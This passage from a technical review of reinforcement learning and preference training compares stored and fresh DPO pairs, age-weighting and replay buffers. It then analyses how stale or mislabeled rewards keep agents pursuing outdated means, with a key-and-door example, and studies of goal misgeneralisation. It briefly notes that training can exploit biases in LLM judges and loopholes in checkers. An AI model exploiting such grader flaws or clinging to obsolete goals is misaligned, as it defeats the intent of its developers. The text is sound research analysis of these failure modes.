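Li and Khashabi kept the algorithm the same and changed only the source of the responses. Their stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 60,000 prompts with responses from many models, from GPT-4 to small open ones. For the fresh pairs, the starting model answered the same prompts. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model for labeling and AlpacaEval to compare the trained models with GPT-4 Turbo.

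With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the better source depended on the kind of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Win rate with fresh pairs minus win rate with stored pairs |
|---|---|
| Maths | +5.7 points |
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

Li and Khashabi predicted that fresh pairs would help on tasks with a checkable answer and make little difference on open-ended ones. The results fit that prediction fairly well, with a small advantage for stored pairs on open-ended prompts. Response length did not explain the pattern. Each category is only part of one benchmark, though, so differences of about three points are weak evidence.

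The SimpleMix method draws half of the pairs from each source. It beat either source used alone with the same total number of pairs. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for two starting models. Tulu 3 is a model the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, and HelpSteer2 is another public preference dataset.

| Starting model and dataset | Before training | Stored pairs | Fresh pairs | Half of each |
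|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| Tulu 3, UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tulu 3, HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |

Mixing also beat two more complex ways of combining the sources, and an equal split beat the other proportions tried. Kim and colleagues' theory gives some support for this. They propose a version of online DPO in which half of each batch comes from the current model and half from a fixed set of responses, chosen before training to vary in every feature. It needs only two rounds, and the number of pairs it needs does not depend on C. UltraFeedback's responses may vary because they come from many models, though the dataset was not designed to vary in every feature.

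Variety alone does not explain the gains. Li and Khashabi tried to get more varied responses from Llama 3.1 by asking for them or by sampling more randomly. The responses got worse, and the win rates were between 21% and 27%, below the 29.4% from mixing. Selecting the stored pairs with the highest total reward usually worked better than selecting those the model was most likely to write. Adding only the best 40% of the stored pairs to the fresh ones improved the results further.

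Pan and colleagues' theory helps explain why quality matters so much. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ [ π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) ]^(1/β) · π_ref(y | x)

When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the original model, π_l and π_ref cancel, and the trained model reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, so it can't be much better than those responses. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the preferred responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. A stored pair can therefore be valuable because a stronger model wrote its preferred response, even if the model being trained would not have written it.

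### The best source can change during training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using stored or fresh pairs in each round. The stored responses again came from UltraFeedback. Before training, the researchers relabeled all the stored pairs with PairRM, a small model that compares responses, and also used it to label the fresh pairs, so outdated labels could not explain a difference in results.

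The table shows AlpacaEval win rates. The version of Zephyr used here has 7 billion parameters and was trained only to imitate examples. Phi-2 is a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

| Pairs used for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
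| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 always gained more from fresh pairs than from stored ones, while Phi-2 always did better with stored pairs but gained little from either. Zephyr did best with stored pairs followed by fresh ones, and reversing the order lowered its win rate by 11 points.

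Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it learns little from comparing its own responses and needs varied examples from elsewhere. Once it can write good responses, higher-quality data work better. To test this, they had Llama 3 write responses for Zephyr that were better than the stored ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored pairs. After a round on stored pairs, the Llama 3 responses raised it by 8.6 points, more stored pairs by 3.0, and fresh pairs by 12.5, so a model's own responses had some advantage beyond quality.

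The researchers also give a simple test for choosing between stored and fresh pairs. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two responses from the current model with each of two stored ones. They recommend fresh pairs if the current model wins more than half of the comparisons across all prompts. At the start, the current model won 62% of the comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, and the recommended source was better each time.

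The test failed once for these models, when stored pairs raised Zephyr's win rate more than fresh pairs did, even though Zephyr had already won 58% of the comparisons after a first round on fresh pairs. The stages also did not fully predict the results with a different loss function, under which Llama 3's win rate fell to 12.7% when it trained on stored pairs and then on fresh ones.

### Why the studies disagree

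The researchers use the same words for different data:

| Study | Writer of the stored responses | Writer of the fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | The starting model | The model as it trains |
| Li and Khashabi | Many other models | The starting model |
| Sun and colleagues | Many other models | The model at the start of each round |

Lanchantin and colleagues thus call responses from the starting model "offline" data, while Li and Khashabi call them "on-policy" data. This difference in terms explains part of the apparent conflict over open-ended prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues found that updating the model that writes the responses helps on such prompts, but they did not test responses from stronger models. Li and Khashabi, who did not update the writing model during training, found that responses from other models can help on these prompts.

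Some disagreement remains between Li and Khashabi's study and Sun and colleagues' study, which used similar starting models, the same stored responses and the same benchmark. Stored pairs raised the win rate by 3.5 points for Llama 3.1 and 3.1 points for Llama 3, but responses from the starting model raised it by 2.9 points in one study and 9.5 in the other. The studies used different models to label the pairs and some different training settings, either of which could have caused the gap. Li and Khashabi acknowledge that they could not search all possible settings. Both studies also used a language model as the judge, and such judges have biases that training can exploit.

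The evidence supports keeping old responses while the models that wrote them are stronger than the current model. These responses become less useful as the current model improves, and mixing them with new ones is a reasonable default. These studies do not show that old labels are still right, because in each one a single labeler applied the same standard throughout.

### Weighting pairs by age when preferences change

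If the standard has changed but nobody can relabel the old pairs, developers can reduce their influence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the current time step, t is the step at which someone labeled the pair, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, the newest pairs have a weight of 1 and pairs from 50 steps earlier have a weight of 0.08.

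Suppose the data cover 100 steps and the standard changed at step 81, so only 20% of the pairs are labeled by the new standard. With equal weights, the model mostly learns the old standard, but with γ = 0.95, the newest 20 steps have 65% of the total weight, so the model mostly learns the new one.

Son and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with simulated changes. They assigned each of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs to one of 100 time steps, then labeled the pairs from early steps with PairRM and those from later steps with another reward model, ArmoRM. They varied when the switch happened and how many pairs the two reward models labeled differently. They then measured the share of new test pairs that the trained model's implied reward ranked in the same order as ArmoRM.

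The weighted method did about as well as ordinary DPO when the labels never changed or when the models disagreed on up to 70% of the pairs. When the models disagreed on more pairs and the switch was recent, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, and the weighted method's accuracy was up to 20 points higher. In a test where the preferred answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians, the weighted method's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt did not help much.

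These tests measure how well a model ranks existing responses, not how good its own responses are. The method also needs to know when people labeled each pair, and its weighting discards information. At γ = 0.95, 10,000 pairs spread evenly over 100 steps carry about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones. The theoretical bound on the loss in reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. When preferences don't change, standard methods can achieve n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes only four times as much.

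Weighting by age lowers the influence of every old pair, including those whose labels are still right. Relabeling keeps all the pairs at full weight, but it requires a judge that applies the current standard correctly. Son and colleagues compared their weighting method with other ways of training on the original labels, but not with relabeling. That comparison would have been easy in their UltraFeedback experiment, since ArmoRM could have labeled the early pairs too, and it would have shown how much accuracy is lost by weighting instead of relabeling.

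### Replaying responses in reinforcement learning

DPO can use responses from any source, but reinforcement learning of language models is almost entirely on-policy, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. One reason is that new experience is easier to collect for a language model than for a robot, because the training program can return to any prompt and generate many responses at once, without an outside environment.

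Another reason is that most off-policy methods for language models rely on noisy importance ratios. Soft actor-critic, which is used for robots, avoids these ratios by learning a critic from old data, but it assumes a manageable set of actions. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000, and the critic is often as large as the language model.

The case for replay is stronger when the model acts as an agent that searches the web or runs code. Ma and colleagues give the example of a search agent trained on 128 prompts at a time. With eight attempts per prompt and up to five searches per attempt, one round can require about 5,000 searches. Collecting this experience can take more than 70% of the training time.

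Their method, FreshPER, keeps up to 50,000 attempts. For each one it stores the whole exchange, including what the environment returned, along with its reward, the probabilities the model gave to its own words, the training step and a priority. After each update on new data, the program makes two more on old attempts, which it draws according to

priority = ( |reward| + a small constant ) · exp( −age/τ )

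Age is the number of training steps since the attempt, and τ is usually 500. An attempt with a reward of 3 from 1,000 steps ago has a priority of about 0.41, so it ranks below a new attempt with a reward of 0.5.

The table shows each method's best score during training. The models had 7 billion parameters for the search and competition-maths tasks, 0.5 billion for the puzzles, and 3 billion for the two tasks with images.

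| Task | New attempts only | Replay without ageing | Replay with ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching | 51% | 34% | 74% |
| Competition maths | 21% | 17% | 24% |
| Box-pushing puzzle, simple | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
| Box-pushing puzzle, hard | −0.84 | −0.85 | −0.51 |
| Crossing a frozen lake, from text | 30% | 28% | 31% |
| Crossing a frozen lake, from images | 27% | 25% | 63% |
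| Geometry with diagrams | 48% | 45% | 48% |

Ageing clearly matters, because replay without it was worse than no replay on every task. The comparison with on-policy training is harder to interpret, since replay also gives the model more updates per attempt. Gains from replay were small on several tasks, and it did not help where the model already solved nearly all the problems or learned them quickly. The right τ also depends on the task. On the simple box puzzle, raising τ from 500 to 1,500 lowered the best score from 2.30 to −0.90.

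Other methods in Yang and colleagues' survey choose old responses in different ways. RLEP mixes answers that a checker has confirmed as correct into every update. ARPO, for agents that operate graphical interfaces, replays a stored success only when all the new attempts at a task fail. RePO can select responses by recency or reward. To limit instability, TOPR gives less weight to failures that the current model is unlikely to repeat, but it keeps reinforcing successes no matter how unlikely they have become.

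### When the grader changes

FreshPER's training procedure does not rescore stored attempts after the grader or verifier changes, and Yang and colleagues do not describe rescoring in any of the replay methods they cover, though other systems may do it. The omission is harmless for many of these tasks, such as maths problems, because their correct answers do not change. But stored rewards would be out of date if a developer added a test to a coding task, fixed a loophole in a checker or retrained a reward model.

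FreshPER also uses the original reward to set an attempt's priority, so both the stored reward and the priority would be wrong after the reward function changed. The effect would fade slowly as the attempt aged. After 1,500 steps, the program would still draw an old attempt about a sixth as often as a new one with the same reward.

Rescoring is straightforward in principle because the buffer holds the full text, but the training code also has to recompute any stored advantages. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common on-policy algorithm that some replay methods extend, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight programs and four pass the tests. The average reward is 0.5, so training makes the four passing programs more likely. If a new test shows that only one of them is correct, the average falls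 to 0.125, the correct program's advantage rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the other three programs' advantages fall from 0.5 to −0.125. Replay with the old advantages would keep reinforcing the three faulty programs, so the training code needs to rescore the whole group.

Rescoring a buffer that keeps only successes can remove faulty programs when the new test is stricter. If the developers relax the test instead, the buffer will be missing some responses that used to fail but would now be correct.

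## How relabeling errors can keep an outdated means valuable

In the key-and-door example, the agent could leave state A for a reward of 0.5, or take a key to state B and open a door whose reward fell from 1 to 0. With correct labels and enough training, the key's value falls to 0 and the agent leaves. But relabeling can bring that value back if the new labels still reward opening the door or reward taking the key. The agent may also keep taking the key after its value falls to 0 if the log contains no record of leaving.

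### A false reward for the old end

Suppose the updated reward model gives opening the door a reward of e instead of 0. This has the same effect as leaving a share e of the door records with their old label, so the agent takes the key if e is above about 0.56.

In general, an error of e on a step that comes k steps after the means adds γᵏe to the value of the means, as long as the agent's best plan includes that step. The table shows how large the error must be to outweigh an alternative worth 0.5.

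| Steps from the means to the old end (k) | Smallest harmful error at γ = 0.9 | Smallest harmful error at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 4.11 | 0.61 |

At γ = 0.9, distance protects the agent from errors at a far-off end. At γ = 0.99 it hardly does.

Much smaller errors matter if the agent can collect the false reward repeatedly. Suppose the door leads to a room where the agent can stay, and the model wrongly assigns a reward of e to every step there. The room is then worth e/(1 − γ), and the key is worth γ²e/(1 − γ). The agent takes the key if e is above 0.062 at γ = 0.9, or above 0.0051 at γ = 0.99.

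Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, ran one of the closest existing tests of whether an agent abandons an old goal. Their environments have two targets, with rewards of 4 and 2. After the agent has learned to go to the better one, that target's reward drops from 4 to 1. The agent then trains while confined to a small zone around that target, so it sees the new reward but gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. When the researchers test it from starting points throughout the environment, it should head for the other target from nearly all of them.

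In a grid world, an agent trained with Sarsa(λ), which learns values directly from the steps it takes, still headed for the old target after the reward changed. Its values outside the zone still reflected the old reward because no new steps had updated them. A relabeled replay buffer could supply those updates, because it would still contain the steps that led to the target.

The researchers also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model of the environment, including its rewards, from a replay buffer, and neither adapted. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, measured the error in DreamerV2's reward model on a simulated arm. With a large buffer full of old records, the model predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the old target, whose true reward was now 1. A model that averaged equal numbers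 of old and new labels would predict this value. Because it is higher than the other target's reward of 2, an agent equally far from both targets would still choose the old one.

When the program instead deleted the oldest records near each new one, the prediction fell to about 1 and the agent came close to the best possible return. This is good evidence that wrong rewards at an old goal can keep an agent returning to it. But the errors came from labels that nobody had updated, so the experiment does not show how often a reward model makes errors of this size after an update.

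### A reward for the means itself

A reward model can also give a reward for taking the key, even though the key was useful only for opening the door. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a person chooses between two clips by comparing the rewards within them. But someone who sees an agent pick up a key may prefer that clip because they expect the agent to open the door next.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is the return that the agent gave up by not acting in the best way. If each action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting,

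regret = V(first state) − [ sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state) ]

where V is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps toward the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts no preference. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first.

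The researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned to play a simple delivery game. The regret model predicted the choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. The advantage is modest, but a second analysis supports it. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the agent's position more.

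Under the regret model, while the door still has a reward of 1, taking the key has a regret of 0 and leaving has a regret of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so a person prefers the key with probability 0.60. If a reward model is fitted on the assumption that people compare only immediate rewards, it must give the key 0.4 more than leaving to match this preference. If leaving has a reward of 0.5, the key gets 0.9, which is its entire instrumental value.

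When the door's reward falls to 0, correcting only the door's label leaves the key with an immediate reward of 0.9, so the agent still takes the key. This is worse than an outdated value in the critic. Training on correct rewards would eventually remove that value, but further training preserves an instrumental value that has become part of the reward.

New comparisons can correct the error if people know that the door is now worthless. They would then prefer taking the key to leaving with probability 0.38. But if the old comparisons stay in the training data with their old labels, the reward model fits a mixture of old and new preferences. It gives taking the key a higher reward than leaving if more than about 55% of the comparisons between these options date from before the change.

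Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, proved a more general result. They assume people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, and together they connect all the states, the usual method with unlimited data learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

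Their main example shows how much damage a small mixture can do. An agent moves from a common state to an instrumental state with reward −1, then to a goal with a large reward M, and then back to the common state. If M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, repeating this cycle earns 0.97 per step. Now suppose a reward model wrongly assigns M/20, or 5, to the instrumental state. Under that model, staying there earns 5 per step, while repeating the cycle earns 1.03. Under the true reward, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

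The damage is so large because the agent can stay at the means but can rarely reach the end. Marklund and colleagues note that real reward models are unlikely to match their definition of a mixture exactly, and their theorem about small mixtures covers only this example.

Several modest errors can also combine. In the key-and-door example, let e_key, e_door and e_leave be the errors in the three labels. The agent takes the key if

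e_key + 0.9e_door − e_leave > 0.5

If the model overrates the key and the door by 0.2 each and underrates leaving by 0.2, the left side is 0.58 and the agent takes the key. None of these errors alone would make it do so.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Not every reward for a means is harmful. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a program can add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

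to the reward for each step without changing which policy is best. Φ, the potential, can be any function that gives each state a number. This method, potential-based shaping, rewards the agent for entering a state with a high potential and subtracts that potential when it leaves. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no other form of bonus is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward.

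Suppose Φ is 1 at B and 0 everywhere else. Taking the key earns a bonus of 0.9, and opening the door incurs a penalty of 1. The door's true reward is now 0, so the key's value is 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, and the bonus cancels out. The table shows what happens if the labels subtract only part of the bonus.

| Bonus for taking the key | Amount subtracted at the door | Value of the key | Agent's choice |
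|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | Leave |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Leave |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Take the key |

The difference is larger if the agent can put the key down and pick it up again. With shaping, each pickup gives a reward of 0.9 and each return to A gives −1 a step later, which is −0.9 after discounting, so a cycle adds nothing. If the agent keeps the bonus, repeating the cycle forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7.

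*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the bonus cancels out only if the final state has a potential of zero. If the state after the door has a potential of 1, perhaps because it once counted as success, the penalty for opening the door is only 0.1. Taking the key then has a value of 0.81, so the agent takes it.

The same paper notes that shaping remains safe if the potential changes during training. But a replay buffer can contain labels from different times. Suppose the program labeled the key records when Φ(B) was 1 and the door records after Φ(B) had fallen to 0. The key records still contain the bonus of 0.9, but the door records subtract nothing to offset it. To avoid this, the program has to compute all the shaping terms in the buffer with the same potential.

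Shaping also explains why reward models that absorb people's expectations often work well until the objective changes. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) showed that if people choose by regret, the usual method learns each action's advantage under the best policy. This advantage is the true reward plus shaping, with the value function as the potential, so a model that learns it exactly leaves the best policy unchanged.

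In the key-and-door example with the old reward, the advantages are 0 for taking the key, 0 for opening the door and −0.4 for leaving. When the door's true reward falls to 0, the developers might relabel the door records with 0. Those records already had that label, so nothing changes and the agent keeps taking the key. On this scale the correct new label is −1, because the label must subtract B's old value. Harmless labels can therefore become harmful when developers change the reward without removing the old shaping.

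Errors in the learned advantages can cause problems even if the objective stays the same. Knox and colleagues (2023) compared two uses of the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds: choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, and treating the function as a reward to maximise over time. The results differed in 75 runs. The researchers predicted which method would do better based on whether the agent could earn a positive total by moving in a loop, and they were right in 73 of the 75. If the agent could do this, treating the function as a reward would lead it to never finish the task.

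### Rewards that depend on how the environment works

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) learns a reward by training a network to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) found that a reward that can depend on both state and action becomes the advantage of the expert's actions. It therefore combines what the expert wanted with the best way to get it in that environment.

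In a maze experiment with AIRL, the agent had to go around the left side of a wall to reach its goal during training. In the test, the left side was blocked and the right side was open. Rewards that depended on both state and action still encouraged new agents to take the old route. The agents consistently reached the goal only when AIRL learned a reward that depended on the state alone.

This is the most direct evidence that a learned reward can keep an outdated means valuable. However, Fu and colleagues changed the environment and kept the goal, whereas relabeling is usually used when the goal changes and the environment stays the same.

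Their method also suggests a way to remove the instrumental value. It splits the learned function into three parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

If the true reward depends only on the state, the outcome of each action is deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected, then g matches the true reward and h matches the value function, each up to a constant. A program could then relabel a buffer with g and discard h, which would keep the old instrumental value out of the new labels. The unknown constant in g could still cause problems in tasks that can end early, as in the office example.

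The method worked less well on a harder task, in which a simulated four-legged robot had to run after the researchers disabled two of its legs. Agents trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for agents trained on the true reward. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a different condition on the environment under which a state-only reward transfers.

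### When the log contains no alternative

If the agent takes the key in every logged episode at A, relabeling cannot add records of leaving. A pessimistic offline algorithm then assigns a low value to leaving, even with correct labels, so the agent takes the key despite correctly valuing it at 0. The pessimistic agent in the lava grid kept fetching its key for a similar reason.

In this case the key is no longer useful as a means, so more accurate labels would not help. An agent that is still collecting experience can record the alternative by exploring. If it chooses at random 10% of the time, it leaves on about one visit in 20.

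Deleting old records can create this problem. When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with random behaviour, DreamerV2's predictions for the old target became correct. But by the end of training near that target, its predictions for everywhere else were wrong. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found the same with a small buffer, in which new records from around the old target replaced those from around the other target.

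In a small grid world, two large buffers brought the agent close to the best return for a while, because new records outnumbered the outdated ones and the buffers still held records of the alternative. Performance then fell as the buffers discarded those records of the alternative too.

Deleting only nearby old records avoided both problems and, in a simulated car task, kept the buffer to about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. Relabeling also keeps records of the alternative, but somebody has to know that the reward has changed and be able to compute the new one. Local deletion requires neither, but the agent has to revisit the place where the reward changed.

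### What the experiments measure

Most experiments on relabeling measure return, which may not show whether an agent still pursues an old means. Suppose the agent could take the key, walk back to A and then leave. At γ = 0.99, the two wasted steps would lower its return from 0.50 to 0.49. An experiment would probably not detect a loss that small, even if the agent took the useless key every time.

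An agent that pursues the old goal can even earn a higher return than one that does not. In Wan and colleagues' grid world, the Sarsa(λ) agent that still headed for the old target earned more than two agents that planned with a learned model. Those two agents mostly moved back and forth and reached neither target.

The frozen-label test on the walking robot, the Gran Turismo study, the evaluation of PoLiCER's resets, and McKinney and colleagues' tests with fresh agents all measured performance, so none of them shows whether an agent kept using a particular means. Hand-made steps, which Michaud and colleagues used, are a better check, because a developer can give a reward model a step in which the agent takes the key when the door is gone and see what label it assigns.

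Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, counted how often an agent used a means that had no purpose. They prompted GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, and its success rate was 100%. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and its success rate was 98.9%.

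In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. But the researchers did not train the model on either task or change a reward. The model may favor keys because they are usually useful in the text it learned from, so the result is weak evidence about relabeling. It does show that counting key pickups can reveal behaviour that the success rate misses.

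Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then changed the reward and trained many of them to find a different object. In tests with pairs of objects, the agents still tended to favour features of the first target, even if the second target did not share them.

These agents learned with PPO, which doesn't use a replay buffer, so the preference must have persisted in the network's weights. The mazes in the second stage contained only the new object, so the agents never learned that the first one had stopped earning a reward. Relabeled records of the first object might have corrected this. The study also tested only preferences for former ends, not for means.

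### A test for the outdated means

Psychologists have a standard test for whether an animal still performs an action after its outcome has lost value. In one version, described in the review *Predictive representations* (2024), a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then feeds the rat until it is full and records whether it keeps pressing. The lever delivers nothing during this test, so the rat cannot learn anything new about the food by pressing it. Rats press less after moderate training but often keep pressing after extensive training.

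A similar test for relabeling would train an agent on the key-and-door task with the original reward, set the door's reward to 0, and relabel the buffer in several ways. After further training, the researchers would freeze the agent and count how often it takes the key when it could leave. The example gives these predictions at γ = 0.9:

| Relabeled data | Value of the key | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
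| Correct labels | 0 | Leave |
| Door labeled 0.3 | 0.27 | Leave |
| Door labeled 0.7 | 0.63 | Take the key |
| Key labeled 0.9 | 0.90 | Take the key |
| Key labeled 0.9 and door labeled −1 | 0 | Leave |
| Correct labels, no records of leaving | 0 | Take the key, if the algorithm is pessimistic |

The test would need two controls. The first is a fresh agent trained on the same relabeled data. If only the original agent keeps taking the key, the cause is probably something left over in its networks. If both agents take it, the labels or the missing records are responsible. The second control is an object that is as noticeable as the key but has never been useful, because an agent might pick up either one just because it is there.

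These predictions follow from arithmetic, but it is harder to know how large the errors of real reward models are. To measure them, the researchers would replace the hand-set labels with those of a reward model trained on people's comparisons, some collected while the door still had its reward and others after people had learned that it was worthless. By varying the share of old comparisons and the length of the clips, they could measure how much reward the model gives to the key and the door, and at what point the agent goes back to taking the key.
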